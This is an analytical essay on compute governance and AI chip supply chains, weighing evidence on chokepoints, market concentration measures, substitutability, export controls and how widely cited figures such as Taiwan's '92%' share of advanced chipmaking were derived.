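# Chokepoints and Unequal Access in AI Compute: What the Evidence Shows

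## What compute governance claims and what would count as evidence

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" is the field's word for processing power and for the chips and data centres that supply it. A government that wants to know who is building large AI models, or to help some builders and hinder others, can count processors, subsidise them or withhold them, and several governments already do. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious stake in the matter. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues write in a summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that suspicion about this is healthy.

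### From chip design to model weights

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work or well suited to it. Epoch AI's primer *What you need to know about AI chips* gives Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series as examples. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, engineers at a design firm spend a year or longer describing the chip's physical layout in detail. They send the design files to a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds the circuits on thin discs of very pure silicon. Most advanced AI chips come from the fabs of one company, TSMC of Taiwan, which relies on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. After fabrication, manufacturers package the part that does the arithmetic together with fast memory and mount the result on a board.

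The finished chip goes to a buyer, often in another country, in which case the sale may require an export licence. The buyer installs it in a data centre alongside thousands of others. Sastry and colleagues calculate that an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

The company that owns AI chips may not be the one that uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI run mostly on capacity rented from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google allocates some of its capacity to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, and rents part of the remainder to outside firms, including Anthropic.

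The developer first uses the chips for training. A current AI model is a network of connections, each with a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, a computer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, says the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers measure this work by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second.

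Running a trained model is called inference. One chatbot answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but popular services produce millions of answers. Sastry and colleagues cite company estimates, both from before ChatGPT's release, that inference took 60% of the energy Google spent on machine learning in 2019–2021 and 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business.

The developer of a trained model can keep the weights private and let customers send requests to its servers (a hosted model), or publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

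The usual unit for comparing stocks of different chips is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026.

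The unit is based on paper specifications and leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year on an Epoch AI index that accounts for both, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If growth rates differ this much between two reasonable measures, national shares may differ too.

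### Why compute and not something else

Building a model takes skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. The political scientist Ben Buchanan named the last three the "AI triad" in 2020. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these inputs to govern because of four properties.

Compute is detectable because a cluster big enough to train a leading model needs a large building, heavy cooling and as much electricity as a town. An owner could still hide the cluster underground or inside another industrial site, as the paper acknowledges, and an inspector who found the building would still have to learn what was running in it.

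Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. The holder can unplug the chip or cut its network connection, and while one job occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity. There is no similar way to keep people from using a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Compute can also be quantified, since anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Talent is harder to measure. Citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and vary by field.

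Lastly, a very concentrated supply chain produces it, with one to three firms at several of the critical steps.

The authors then grade the ingredients of AI, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on all four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
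| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These grades are the authors' judgements, made without a stated scoring rule, so another team could not repeat the exercise and check the result. Some grades are debatable. Data gets "medium" for excludability, although the paper describes published data as having low excludability; the grade depends on how much weight one gives to data that firms keep private. The last row also differs in kind from the others, because the number of firms able to make chips can change, as the paper acknowledges, while chips remain physical objects whatever the state of the market.

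Sastry and colleagues sort what a government could do with a resource like this into visibility, allocation and enforcement. They say they reached this scheme by trial and error, and its categories overlap.

Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach the model threshold in about twelve days.

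Allocation means changing who gets compute. The United States and Britain have set up national research resources that give academics access to AI hardware they could not otherwise afford. Export controls also change allocation, but by restricting access.

Enforcement means using compute to make people follow a rule, and the ideas for doing this are the least mature. One is to sell chips that can form fast connections with only a few others, so that nobody could assemble them into a cluster for training a leading model. Heim and colleagues note that no such chip existed when they wrote. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more generally that policy instruments that rely on hardware controls tend to assume the controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

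### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments for compute governance often conflate three claims: that a stage of the supply chain is concentrated, that someone can use that stage to exclude others, and that exclusion changes what AI gets built. A statement like "one company makes nearly all the chips" supports only the first, though readers can easily take it to imply all three.

The grades above show that concentration does not guarantee exclusion. Trained models score "high" on concentration because few organisations can build the best ones, but only "medium" on excludability because a copy of the weights can leak or its owner can publish it. Chips are harder to copy, but they can be resold. Only whoever holds a chip can unplug it, so a designer that has sold one, or a government that has licensed the sale, can refuse only the next sale. Even that refusal achieves little if the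 buyer can find a substitute, go through a middleman or rent the same chip abroad. Market shares therefore cannot establish exclusion. Better evidence would be a case in which a supplier or government refused a buyer, together with a record of what the buyer did next.

The claim about what gets built is harder still to test, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and that the first groups to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 either had plenty of compute or had received large grants of it. These facts suggest that compute affects what gets built. But organisations with plenty of compute also tend to have more engineers and data, so the pattern alone cannot show how a shortage of chips would have affected them.

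Some capable systems needed little compute to train. Heim and colleagues observe that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that many projects now depend less on large central clusters. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because the stronger model must already exist, distillation is better suited to spreading existing capabilities than to developing new ones.

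Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability, but Heim and colleagues argue that the most capable models will still come from the few actors with the most compute, as long as adding compute keeps improving performance. If they are right, restricting compute is better suited to preserving a lead than to permanently denying others a particular capability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

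*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects to moving from treating compute as a bottleneck for frontier research to treating it as a measure of how easily someone could turn AI into a weapon. The AlphaFold figures show why the second is a separate question, since a specialised model can be very important and still fall far below any compute threshold designed for chatbots.

### Unequal access and how to measure it

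Prices, waiting lists and the location of data centres exclude some people from using a technology, even when nobody intends it. Access stratification means systematic differences between countries, institutions or classes of customer in which chips, how much compute or which models they can use. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces it to the same properties that attract regulators, because owners tend to restrict access to a resource that is easy to meter and deny. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide" between research institutions with specialised hardware and those without. For hosted models, *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) points to subscriptions and usage quotas that distribute access by purchasing power.

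Claims about stratification rest on evidence of very uneven quality, and it helps to know which of five kinds one is looking at.

An administrative record is something an authority wrote down in the course of its work, such as a customs declaration. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page calls the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The records don't support a stronger claim, because two customs services can also disagree when they classify goods differently or attribute them to different countries, and neither record names the final user.

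A census of public listings counts everything that providers advertise. Researchers have done this for cloud regions, the clusters of linked data centres that a provider offers as one location, and *The Hidden Costs of AI* (2025) cites their finding that only a handful of countries host regions with advanced GPUs. Such a count is easy to repeat, but it misses private facilities and shows where machines are, which is a poor guide to who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same warning about its own location data, since customers can access many of the systems remotely.

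Surveys give more direct evidence about users. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites one in which 66% of scientists rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or less. That figure includes people who chose the midpoint and were neither pleased nor displeased. Satisfaction also depends on what people hoped to do, as well as on the computing they have.

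A model-based estimate fills in a number that nobody has published. Outside estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025, for example, differ widely. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites figures of about 800,000 chips from one analyst firm, 700,000 from another and 200,000 from the US Commerce Department, though the last may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. The paper uses roughly 800,000, largely because the firm behind that figure gave the most detail. It then simulates the remaining uncertainty in chip counts and speeds, which gives an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. By the same conversion, the Commerce Department's figure would be about 150,000 at most, far below the interval. The interval therefore reflects the uncertainty that remained after a source was chosen, and leaves out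 the larger disagreement between sources.

Some claims are unsupported assertions, in which a number is repeated from text to text without the method that produced it. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* also repeats the claim that only 5% of Africa's AI research community has access to the compute it needs for complex tasks. It cites a reference but doesn't give the sample size or date, or explain what counted as a complex task or as access. The figure may be right, but a reader who has only that sentence cannot check it or compare it with a figure for anywhere else.

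## How researchers identify a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers, and such poor substitutes, that whoever controls it can deny others the product. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses much the same two conditions: the controller supplies a dominant share of an input to the threatened economy, and that economy would struggle to find an alternative. Researchers know far more about shares than about alternatives, because companies report their sales but nobody reports how customers would have managed without those companies.

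### Market shares and the HHI

The simplest measure is the largest supplier's share of the market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) includes every supplier and is the sum of their squared percentage shares. A market split 90 to 10 between two firms scores 8,100 + 100 = 8,200. A market split equally among four firms scores 4 × 625 = 2,500, and a monopoly scores the maximum of 10,000.

Because the index squares each firm's market share, the largest supplier accounts for most of the total. If ten firms with 1% each replaced the 10% rival, the index would fall only from 8,200 to 8,110. The difference might matter a lot to a buyer who had just lost the main supplier, since one established rival may be able to expand when ten tiny ones cannot.

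The economist Albert Hirschman devised the index for a 1945 book on how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. Economists now mostly apply it to firms, but Hirschman meant it to measure the power of nations, as Clayton and colleagues point out. The index can give a very different result depending on whether it is calculated for firms or for countries.

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) estimates how much each country's firms contributed to the value of the world's chip supply chain. The United States had 39%, South Korea 16%, Japan 14%, Taiwan 12%, Europe 11%, China 6% and everyone else 2%. Counting each of these as one supplier gives an HHI of about 2,280, a little below that of the market with four equal firms. If the United States and its allies on that list are instead counted as a single supplier, their joint share is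 92% and the HHI rises to about 8,500. The higher figure is only as good as the assumption that the allies would stay united.

The definition of the product matters just as much. In the same estimates, firms from Taiwan have 19% of chip fabrication, and the HHI by country is about 2,150. Sastry and colleagues give TSMC roughly 90% of a narrower market in 2020 and Samsung the other 10%, for an HHI of about 8,200. They count only contract manufacturing, in which factories make chips for outside customers, and only processes of "10 nanometres" and below (smaller numbers denote more advanced processes). This excludes Intel, which was making advanced chips to its own designs. With older processes included, TSMC and Samsung together had 74.3% of contract manufacturing.

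For a company that designs AI chips but has no factory, the relevant market is the narrow one, which excludes old production lines that can't make its chips and factories that don't take outside orders. A government worried about the supply of car chips would want the figure for the broader market.

### Mapping the suppliers of each input

An index for a whole industry can hide a single irreplaceable material or machine. Khan and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore broke the supply chain into its parts. They estimated national shares for each part from company accounts and the work of trade associations and market-research firms. Most of their data describe 2019. A selection shows how uneven the parts are:

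| Segment | Share of total value added | Largest national share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 1.5% | United States, 96% | under 1% |
| Silicon wafers | 2.5% | Japan, 56% | 4% |
| Fabrication machines | 14.9% | United States, 44% | 1% |
| Chip design | 29.8% | United States, 47% | 5% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | United States, 33% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | Taiwan, 29% | 14% |

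An input's revenue is a poor guide to how much damage its loss would do. Design software adds only 1.5% of the value in the chip supply chain, but engineers cannot lay out a chip with billions of transistors by hand.

Khan and colleagues then rated each country's capabilities on a four-level scale, using their own judgement. They call a segment a chokepoint for China if China's capabilities in it are low, minimal or absent. They also say chokepoints involve items that only the United States and its allies produce. This second condition is stricter, since a country with low capabilities may still produce some of the items.

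Neither version requires a dominant firm. A market with ten competing American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers would qualify as long as China had no capable producer of its own. If one of the ten refused to sell, the others would take the order, so several governments would have to act together to close the market to China. The map shows where an alliance could exclude China, but not necessarily where any one company or country could do so alone.

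Even a detailed map has categories that are too broad for some purposes. Chinese companies had 21% of the world's contract capacity for logic chips, the kind that do calculations. But SMIC, the most advanced of them, could process only 6,000 wafers a month on its best production line, which was 0.2% of world logic capacity at that level or better.

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory turned these estimates into a public dataset in October 2022. Its documentation, *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset*, warns that some figures came from vendors and industry groups that don't fully disclose their methods. The researchers considered these sources credible but could not vet them in detail.

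In July 2025 the Emerging Technology Observatory replaced most of the 2019 figures with 2024 figures and added shares for individual companies. Some inputs still have figures from 2019 or 2022, according to the documentation for its *Supply Chain Explorer*, the website that displays the data. Most of the new figures come from TechInsights, a market-research firm. CSET explains that companies report their revenue to TechInsights, which supplements it with public information and modelling. The shares are therefore partly a survey and partly a model-based estimate. They leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself, and they don't show where the buyers are.

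The update shows how quickly such a map can become outdated. Chinese firms' share of the market for machines that polish wafers flat rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. Their share for deposition machines, which coat wafers with thin films, rose from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024. But they had more than 10% of the market for one deposition technique, physical vapour deposition, and less than 1% for the most advanced one, which lays down films atom by atom. Someone who saw only the 7% could conclude either that China was catching up in deposition or that it had barely started.

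The Observatory assigns each company to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. For example, China and Japan tie for the largest share of the market for dry stripping tools, which remove leftover material from wafers, at 35% each. But the largest supplier counted as Chinese is Mattson Technology, a US-based firm that Beijing E-Town bought in 2016. Ownership matters for working out who collects the profits or who might give the company orders, but the location of Mattson's engineers and factories also matters to an American export regulator.

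Researchers who need to know where chips are made can use the OECD's *The chip landscape*, which has commercial data on the location and capacity of individual fabs and the kinds of chips each can make. CSET's figures give shares by company headquarters, so they don't show where an earthquake or a blockade would stop production.

Researchers can also map the buyers of a scarce input. For each quarter of 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI estimates the quantities of advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that went into chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Broadcom helps design Google's chips, but Epoch AI attributes them to Google because Google uses them. Unlike a list of suppliers, such data can show which designer a shortage would hurt most.

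The *Supply Chain Explorer* also has a filter for market concentration. An input gets the darkest shade if suppliers from one country have more than 75% of the market, and a medium shade if suppliers from two or three countries do. Machines for chemical vapour deposition, another coating technique, get the darkest shade because American firms have 78% of the market. Those firms include Applied Materials and Lam Research, which compete with each other, so the filter is better suited to finding markets that a government might close than markets where a company can set its price. The 75% cut-off has no particular basis in theory, and whether a country with 78% of a market can coerce a buyer depends on what the buyer can get from the remaining suppliers.

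### Combining share with substitutability

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave an influential account of this kind of power in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). Global networks in finance and communications tend to grow around a few hubs because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state can use a hub to watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or to shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"), but only if it has legal power over the hub and institutions able to exercise that power.

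Market shares don't show who has the legal power to cut others off. SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank transfers, is a Belgian cooperative, so the United States needs Europe's help to cut anyone off from it. Chip manufacturing is concentrated for different reasons than payment systems are, mainly know-how and the rising cost of each new generation of factories, but researchers still have to ask which government has jurisdiction.

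*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the loss a target would suffer if cut off from a country's products as its measure of that country's power. The country can threaten to cut off access unless the target does what it asks. The target gives in only if complying would harm it no more than losing access would, so the size of that loss limits what the country can demand.

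The loss depends on how well other suppliers can replace the missing supply. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to the others, buyers cut their relative purchases from it by about σ percent. A high σ means the products are nearly interchangeable.

Let P be the price of a basket of similar inputs from several suppliers. In the standard constant-elasticity model, with σ above 1, P^(1−σ) is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each supplier's fraction of that sum equals its fraction of the buyer's spending. Taking away suppliers with a combined spending share s removes the fraction s from the sum. The new price P′ must then satisfy P′^(1−σ) = (1 − s) × P^(1−σ), which gives

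P′ / P = (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

Clayton and colleagues write the same expression as (1/(1 − s))^(1/(σ−1)), with a different letter for the share. "Price" here means the cost of getting the same use out of the basket, so it includes the trouble of working with inferior substitutes. The formula gives these multiples of the original cost:

| Share of spending lost | σ = 5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 |
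| 85% | 1.61 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 10 |
| 95% | 2.11 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 100 |

Losing half the supply of an input that is hard to replace (σ = 2) doubles the cost, while losing 90% of the supply of one that is easier to replace (σ = 5) raises it by only 78%. A ranking by market share would wrongly place the supplier with 90% above the supplier with half.

The damage also grows faster as the share approaches 100%. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a small alternative supplier can make a country much more secure. In the magazine article, they argue that a rival with even 10% of the market would let a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure a dominant power could exert.

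That claim seems too strong for inputs that are very hard to replace. For financial services, the technical paper sets σ at 1.78. At that value, cutting the dominant power's share from 99% to 90% reduces the cost multiple for foreign services from about 370 to about 19, which is a large improvement but would still be harmful.

The formula covers only the foreign part of the target's purchases, so the full measure also allows for domestic production. If a country buys 40% of its goods abroad and loses 90% of that supply, the cost of the foreign basket rises by 58% under the paper's main settings for goods (σ = 6 between foreign suppliers, and 3 between foreign and domestic ones). The cost of all its goods rises by only about 15%, because buyers switch to domestic producers. The last step is to weight the result by how much the whole economy spends on that kind of input.

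Using data for 2019, Clayton and colleagues find that finance is an important source of American power and that almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing. Their main estimates group chips with all other goods and non-financial services, so they cannot show how much power comes from any stage of the chip supply chain. Clayton and colleagues note that such broad categories may hide narrower inputs that China dominates, such as rare earths.

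Applying the method to AI chips would require a value for σ, which the paper calls notoriously difficult to estimate. Assuming that σ stays constant would also be risky, because an elasticity estimated from ordinary price changes might be a poor guide to what happens when 90% of the supply vanishes. The model also holds prices fixed, on the assumption that the target is small enough for the remaining suppliers to serve without charging more. That is reasonable for a small country buying a common product, but China is a huge buyer of chips, and a supplier with 10% of the world market could not meet all its needs at the old price.

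Economists also disagree about how leverage grows as import share rises. *International Power* (2025) measures leverage by the share of the target's imports that comes from the coercing country, averaged across sectors, with more weight on sectors where trade responds less to price. Within a sector, an increase in that share from 85% to 95% would then raise leverage by about 12%. In the formula above, the same increase raises the (logarithmic) loss on the foreign basket by 58%, whatever σ is. The case for building a small alternative supplier is much weaker if the 12% figure is right.

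*International Power* also takes retaliation into account. A country that can cut off another's chip supply may depend on that country for minerals, in which case its power comes from the difference between the two dependencies. A list of chokepoints that covers only one side's vulnerabilities will exaggerate the other side's power.

All these measures estimate what a threat could do. Evidence of what threats have done is harder to find. The previous section suggested looking for cases in which a supplier refused a buyer, but the most powerful threats may leave no refusal to record, because the target gives in before losing its supply. Clayton and colleagues try to get around this by having language models read analysts' reports and earnings calls, where analysts and executives discuss threats that nobody has carried out. They found that Western firms mostly reported complying with American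 demands to sell less of certain technologies to China, and that Chinese firms responded to controls on chips by spending more on research. This is still testimony from executives who have reasons to sound law-abiding or resilient to investors.

### How long a replacement takes

A supplier's market share in a single year doesn't show whether a customer who lost that supplier would need six months or fifteen years to replace it. The replacement time is one of the most important things for a government to know when deciding whether to use a chokepoint.

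The model of Clayton and colleagues doesn't cover this either. It assumes that buyers have had time to rearrange all their purchases, which the paper calls the medium run, and it leaves the time needed to build new capacity to future research. Reading the table of cost multiples from right to left gives a rough idea of what happens before then. Just after a cutoff, a buyer's contracts, designs and staff still fit the old supplier, so σ may be close to 2. If σ rises to 5 as the buyer adapts, the buyer's cost after losing 90% of supply at the same chokepoint falls from 10 times the original to 1.78 times.

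Past cases give some evidence of how long adaptation takes. Sastry and colleagues note that the most advanced lithography machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. A second developer would probably need less time and money, since it would already know that the method works. Experienced firms can also face delays. Khan and colleagues reported in early 2021 that Intel, which had made leading chips for decades, was behind schedule on its next process and did not expect to introduce it until 2022 or early 2023.

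Researchers can check for chokepoints more systematically by looking at recent changes in market share. CSET found that between 2019 and 2024, Chinese firms gained eight percentage points in polishing machines and six in etching and cleaning machines. They gained almost nothing in lithography, and even for older chips their share of one type of lithography machine was only 4%. Five years seem to have been enough for real progress in polishing but far too few for lithography. But CSET warns that market share lags behind innovation, so a working Chinese prototype would not appear in these figures until customers had bought it.

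How soon a cutoff does harm depends partly on whether it affects materials, which production uses up, or tools, which last for years. The Observatory's dataset distinguishes the two. A fab that loses its supply of a special chemical has to stop when its stocks run out. A fab that loses access to new machines can keep using its old ones, although it cannot expand and may struggle with repairs. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) describes Dutch rules that required ASML to get government approval before repairing certain machines or supplying spare parts for them. A seller can usually refuse only future orders, but these rules extend control to machines already sold.

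A substitute may also be practical for some buyers but not others. Vipra and Myers West cite an estimate that AI chips made with older processes are 33 times less cost-effective than leading ones. A wealthy buyer with a small, urgent project might pay the difference. A developer competing to train the largest models probably couldn't, so the same chip shortage may stop one customer's project and only make another's more expensive.

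### Three readings of a concentrated supply chain

Even people who accept the same market share figures disagree about whether concentration is good. Sastry and colleagues see concentration as an opportunity, because a regulator would have few suppliers to supervise. They support this with a chart of market shares along the supply chain.

The chart's caption lists nine sources but doesn't match them to individual numbers. Some can be matched using the footnotes and main text. The paper cites Hwang (2022) for TSMC's share, which is for 2020. For the cloud market, it cites a study of the United Kingdom by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Nvidia's share of over 90% is only for data-centre GPUs. Because the chart combines shares from different years and kinds of market, it isn't a sound basis for judging which stage is the most concentrated.

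The caption also says that AI chip design and production each have fewer than three suppliers. Khan and colleagues list nine companies besides Nvidia and AMD that were already designing specialised AI chips in 2019, and count three with advanced production capacity. The caption is defensible only if "supplier" means a company with a large share of a narrowly defined market. The supply chain is concentrated on either count, but a regulator would need a different plan to supervise eleven chip designers than to supervise two, particularly as four of the nine were Chinese.

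Vipra and Myers West, writing for the AI Now Institute, see the same concentration as a source of private power. They argue that companies that control scarce compute can charge smaller firms more, lock them into one provider's cloud and shape what kinds of AI get built. Their evidence is mostly about scarcity. Microsoft listed the supply of GPUs as a risk in its annual report and was reportedly rationing access to its hardware. The cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion using its Nvidia chips as collateral.

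These facts show that chips were hard to get in 2023, but not that concentration was the reason, because a sudden rise in demand can cause queues in a competitive industry too. High prices that persisted after supply caught up, or contracts that penalised customers for leaving, would be better evidence of market power.

The two readings lead to conflicting policies. Vipra and Myers West point to antitrust enforcement and to rules that stop suppliers from discriminating between customers. If antitrust action produced a dozen strong chip designers, customers would have more choice, but a safety regulator would have more companies to watch. A non-discrimination rule might make it harder to refuse chips to a reckless developer, unless it included a safety exception. Sastry and colleagues do acknowledge that governing compute risks centralising power.

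Clayton and colleagues treat concentration as a tool states can use to coerce one another. They argue that it weakens with use, because countries that expect pressure build alternatives, even expensive ones. After Western sanctions in 2014, Russia developed its domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. They conclude that a dominant country can gain by credibly promising to limit its demands, because others will then have less reason to seek alternatives. If they are right, each use of compute controls makes the supply chain a little less useful for later controls, including those meant for safety.

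Researchers disagree about whether this has happened with chips. CSET argues that export controls accelerated China's efforts to make its own chipmaking machines, and almost certainly added to the demand that helped Chinese suppliers grow. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues instead that China had adopted the goal and the subsidies before any serious controls existed, and that it made its greatest progress in sectors without controls. By this account, a technology's complexity predicts China's progress better than the controls do.

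The two positions are compatible, since China could have wanted its own industry all along and still have moved faster once its fabs could no longer buy certain foreign machines. The CSIS comparison between sectors also has selection bias, because governments tend to restrict the technologies that are hardest to copy. Progress in those sectors would probably be slow even if the controls had sped it up. A fairer test would compare controlled and uncontrolled machines that are similarly hard to copy, before and after the rules took effect.

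## Concentration in chip production

### Lithography machines

Lithography is the step in which a fab prints circuits onto a wafer. A machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths of light can print finer detail. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the US chip industry's trade association (SIA), describes how a laser in the machine vaporises droplets of molten tin to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors then project the light onto the wafer in a vacuum, because air would absorb it. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or more.

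BCG and SIA put ASML's share of the EUV market at practically 100%. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024), an update to their work, reports that one European company, evidently ASML, has 87% of the market for lithography machines of all kinds. The second figure matters to a fab that can't get EUV machines, because ASML is also the main seller of the next-best machines.

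Like the Dutch government, the American and German governments could potentially block the supply of EUV machines. The light source comes from Cymer, an American subsidiary of ASML, and the mirrors come from the German firm Zeiss, so either country could in principle stop production by withholding its part. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers, and 27% of those suppliers are in North America.

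Fabs can also print fine patterns with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way. The extra steps take time and create more chances for error, and Sastry and colleagues mention a significant efficiency penalty. A fab without EUV machines, which only ASML makes, can therefore still produce advanced chips, but at a higher cost.

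Building a rival EUV machine would probably take longer than replacing any other part of the supply chain. Researchers first demonstrated the technology in 1986, but fabs didn't begin using it in production until 2018, after ASML had spent $8 billion on the final stage of development. A newcomer might also have to replace many of ASML's 5,000 suppliers.

### Where the 90% figures come from

A common claim is that TSMC, or Taiwan, makes 90% of the world's advanced chips. At least two different statistics fit that description.

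One is TSMC's share of advanced contract manufacturing in 2020, from Sastry and colleagues, which leaves out Intel.

BCG and SIA estimate that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in 2019, and South Korea 8%. The figure for Taiwan covers all fabs there, whoever owns them, including any that make their owners' own designs. The estimate leaves out Intel, because its best process at the time was called "10 nanometres" and the category includes only chips below that. Yet the accompanying text names Intel as one of three firms able to make advanced chips, which it defines as 10 nanometres *or* below. The "10 nanometres" label was partly marketing. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of the process "Intel 7", because its transistors were about as dense as those in its rivals' 7-nanometre chips.

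The category below 10 nanometres was also tiny, at 2% of world chip capacity. The next category, from 10 to 22 nanometres, accounted for 8%, of which the United States had 43% and Taiwan 28%. Across both categories, Taiwan had about 41% of capacity and the United States about 34%. Taiwan therefore looked like either a near-monopolist or the larger of two leading producers in 2019, depending on the cut-off.

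These details disappeared as the figure spread. In a summary, SIA wrote that Taiwan "currently" has 92% of the most advanced capacity, without mentioning that the figure was for 2019. In the same summary, SIA called for government incentives for chipmaking, from which its members stood to benefit. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but it helps explain why the industry chose to publicise it.

Varadarajan and colleagues put Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nanometres at 69% in 2022 and South Korea's at 31%. Taiwan's share was 23 percentage points lower than three years earlier, which is a surprisingly large fall. Samsung was expanding in South Korea, but changes in how the underlying database classified fabs could account for some of the fall.

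The market-research firm TrendForce uses a different cutoff. According to its figures for 2023, reported by Evertiq, Taiwan had 68% of capacity at 16/14 nanometres and below, and nearly 80% for the generations that use EUV, such as 7 nanometres and beyond.

More recent figures mostly cover wider markets. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of contract-manufacturing revenue across old and new processes in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* shows TSMC's share rising from 69% at the end of 2024 to 73% in early 2026. The two series agree closely, although both firms estimate Samsung's contract revenue, which Samsung doesn't publish separately. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, forecasts only 44% for TSMC in 2026, because the research firm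 IDC defines the market more broadly, including companies that make their own non-memory chips.

| Share | Whose | Of what | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Taiwan | Logic capacity below 10 nm | 2019 | BCG and SIA |
| About 90% | TSMC | Contract manufacturing at 10 nm and below | 2020 | Sastry and colleagues |
| 69% | Taiwan | Logic capacity below 10 nm | 2022 | Varadarajan and colleagues |
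| Nearly 80% | Taiwan | Capacity for EUV-generation processes | 2023 | Evertiq |
| 68% | Taiwan | Capacity at 16/14 nm and below | 2023 | Evertiq |
| 72.5% | TSMC | Contract-manufacturing revenue, all processes | April–June 2026 | TrendForce |
| 44% | TSMC | IDC's broader "Foundry 2.0" market | 2026 forecast | Zeng |

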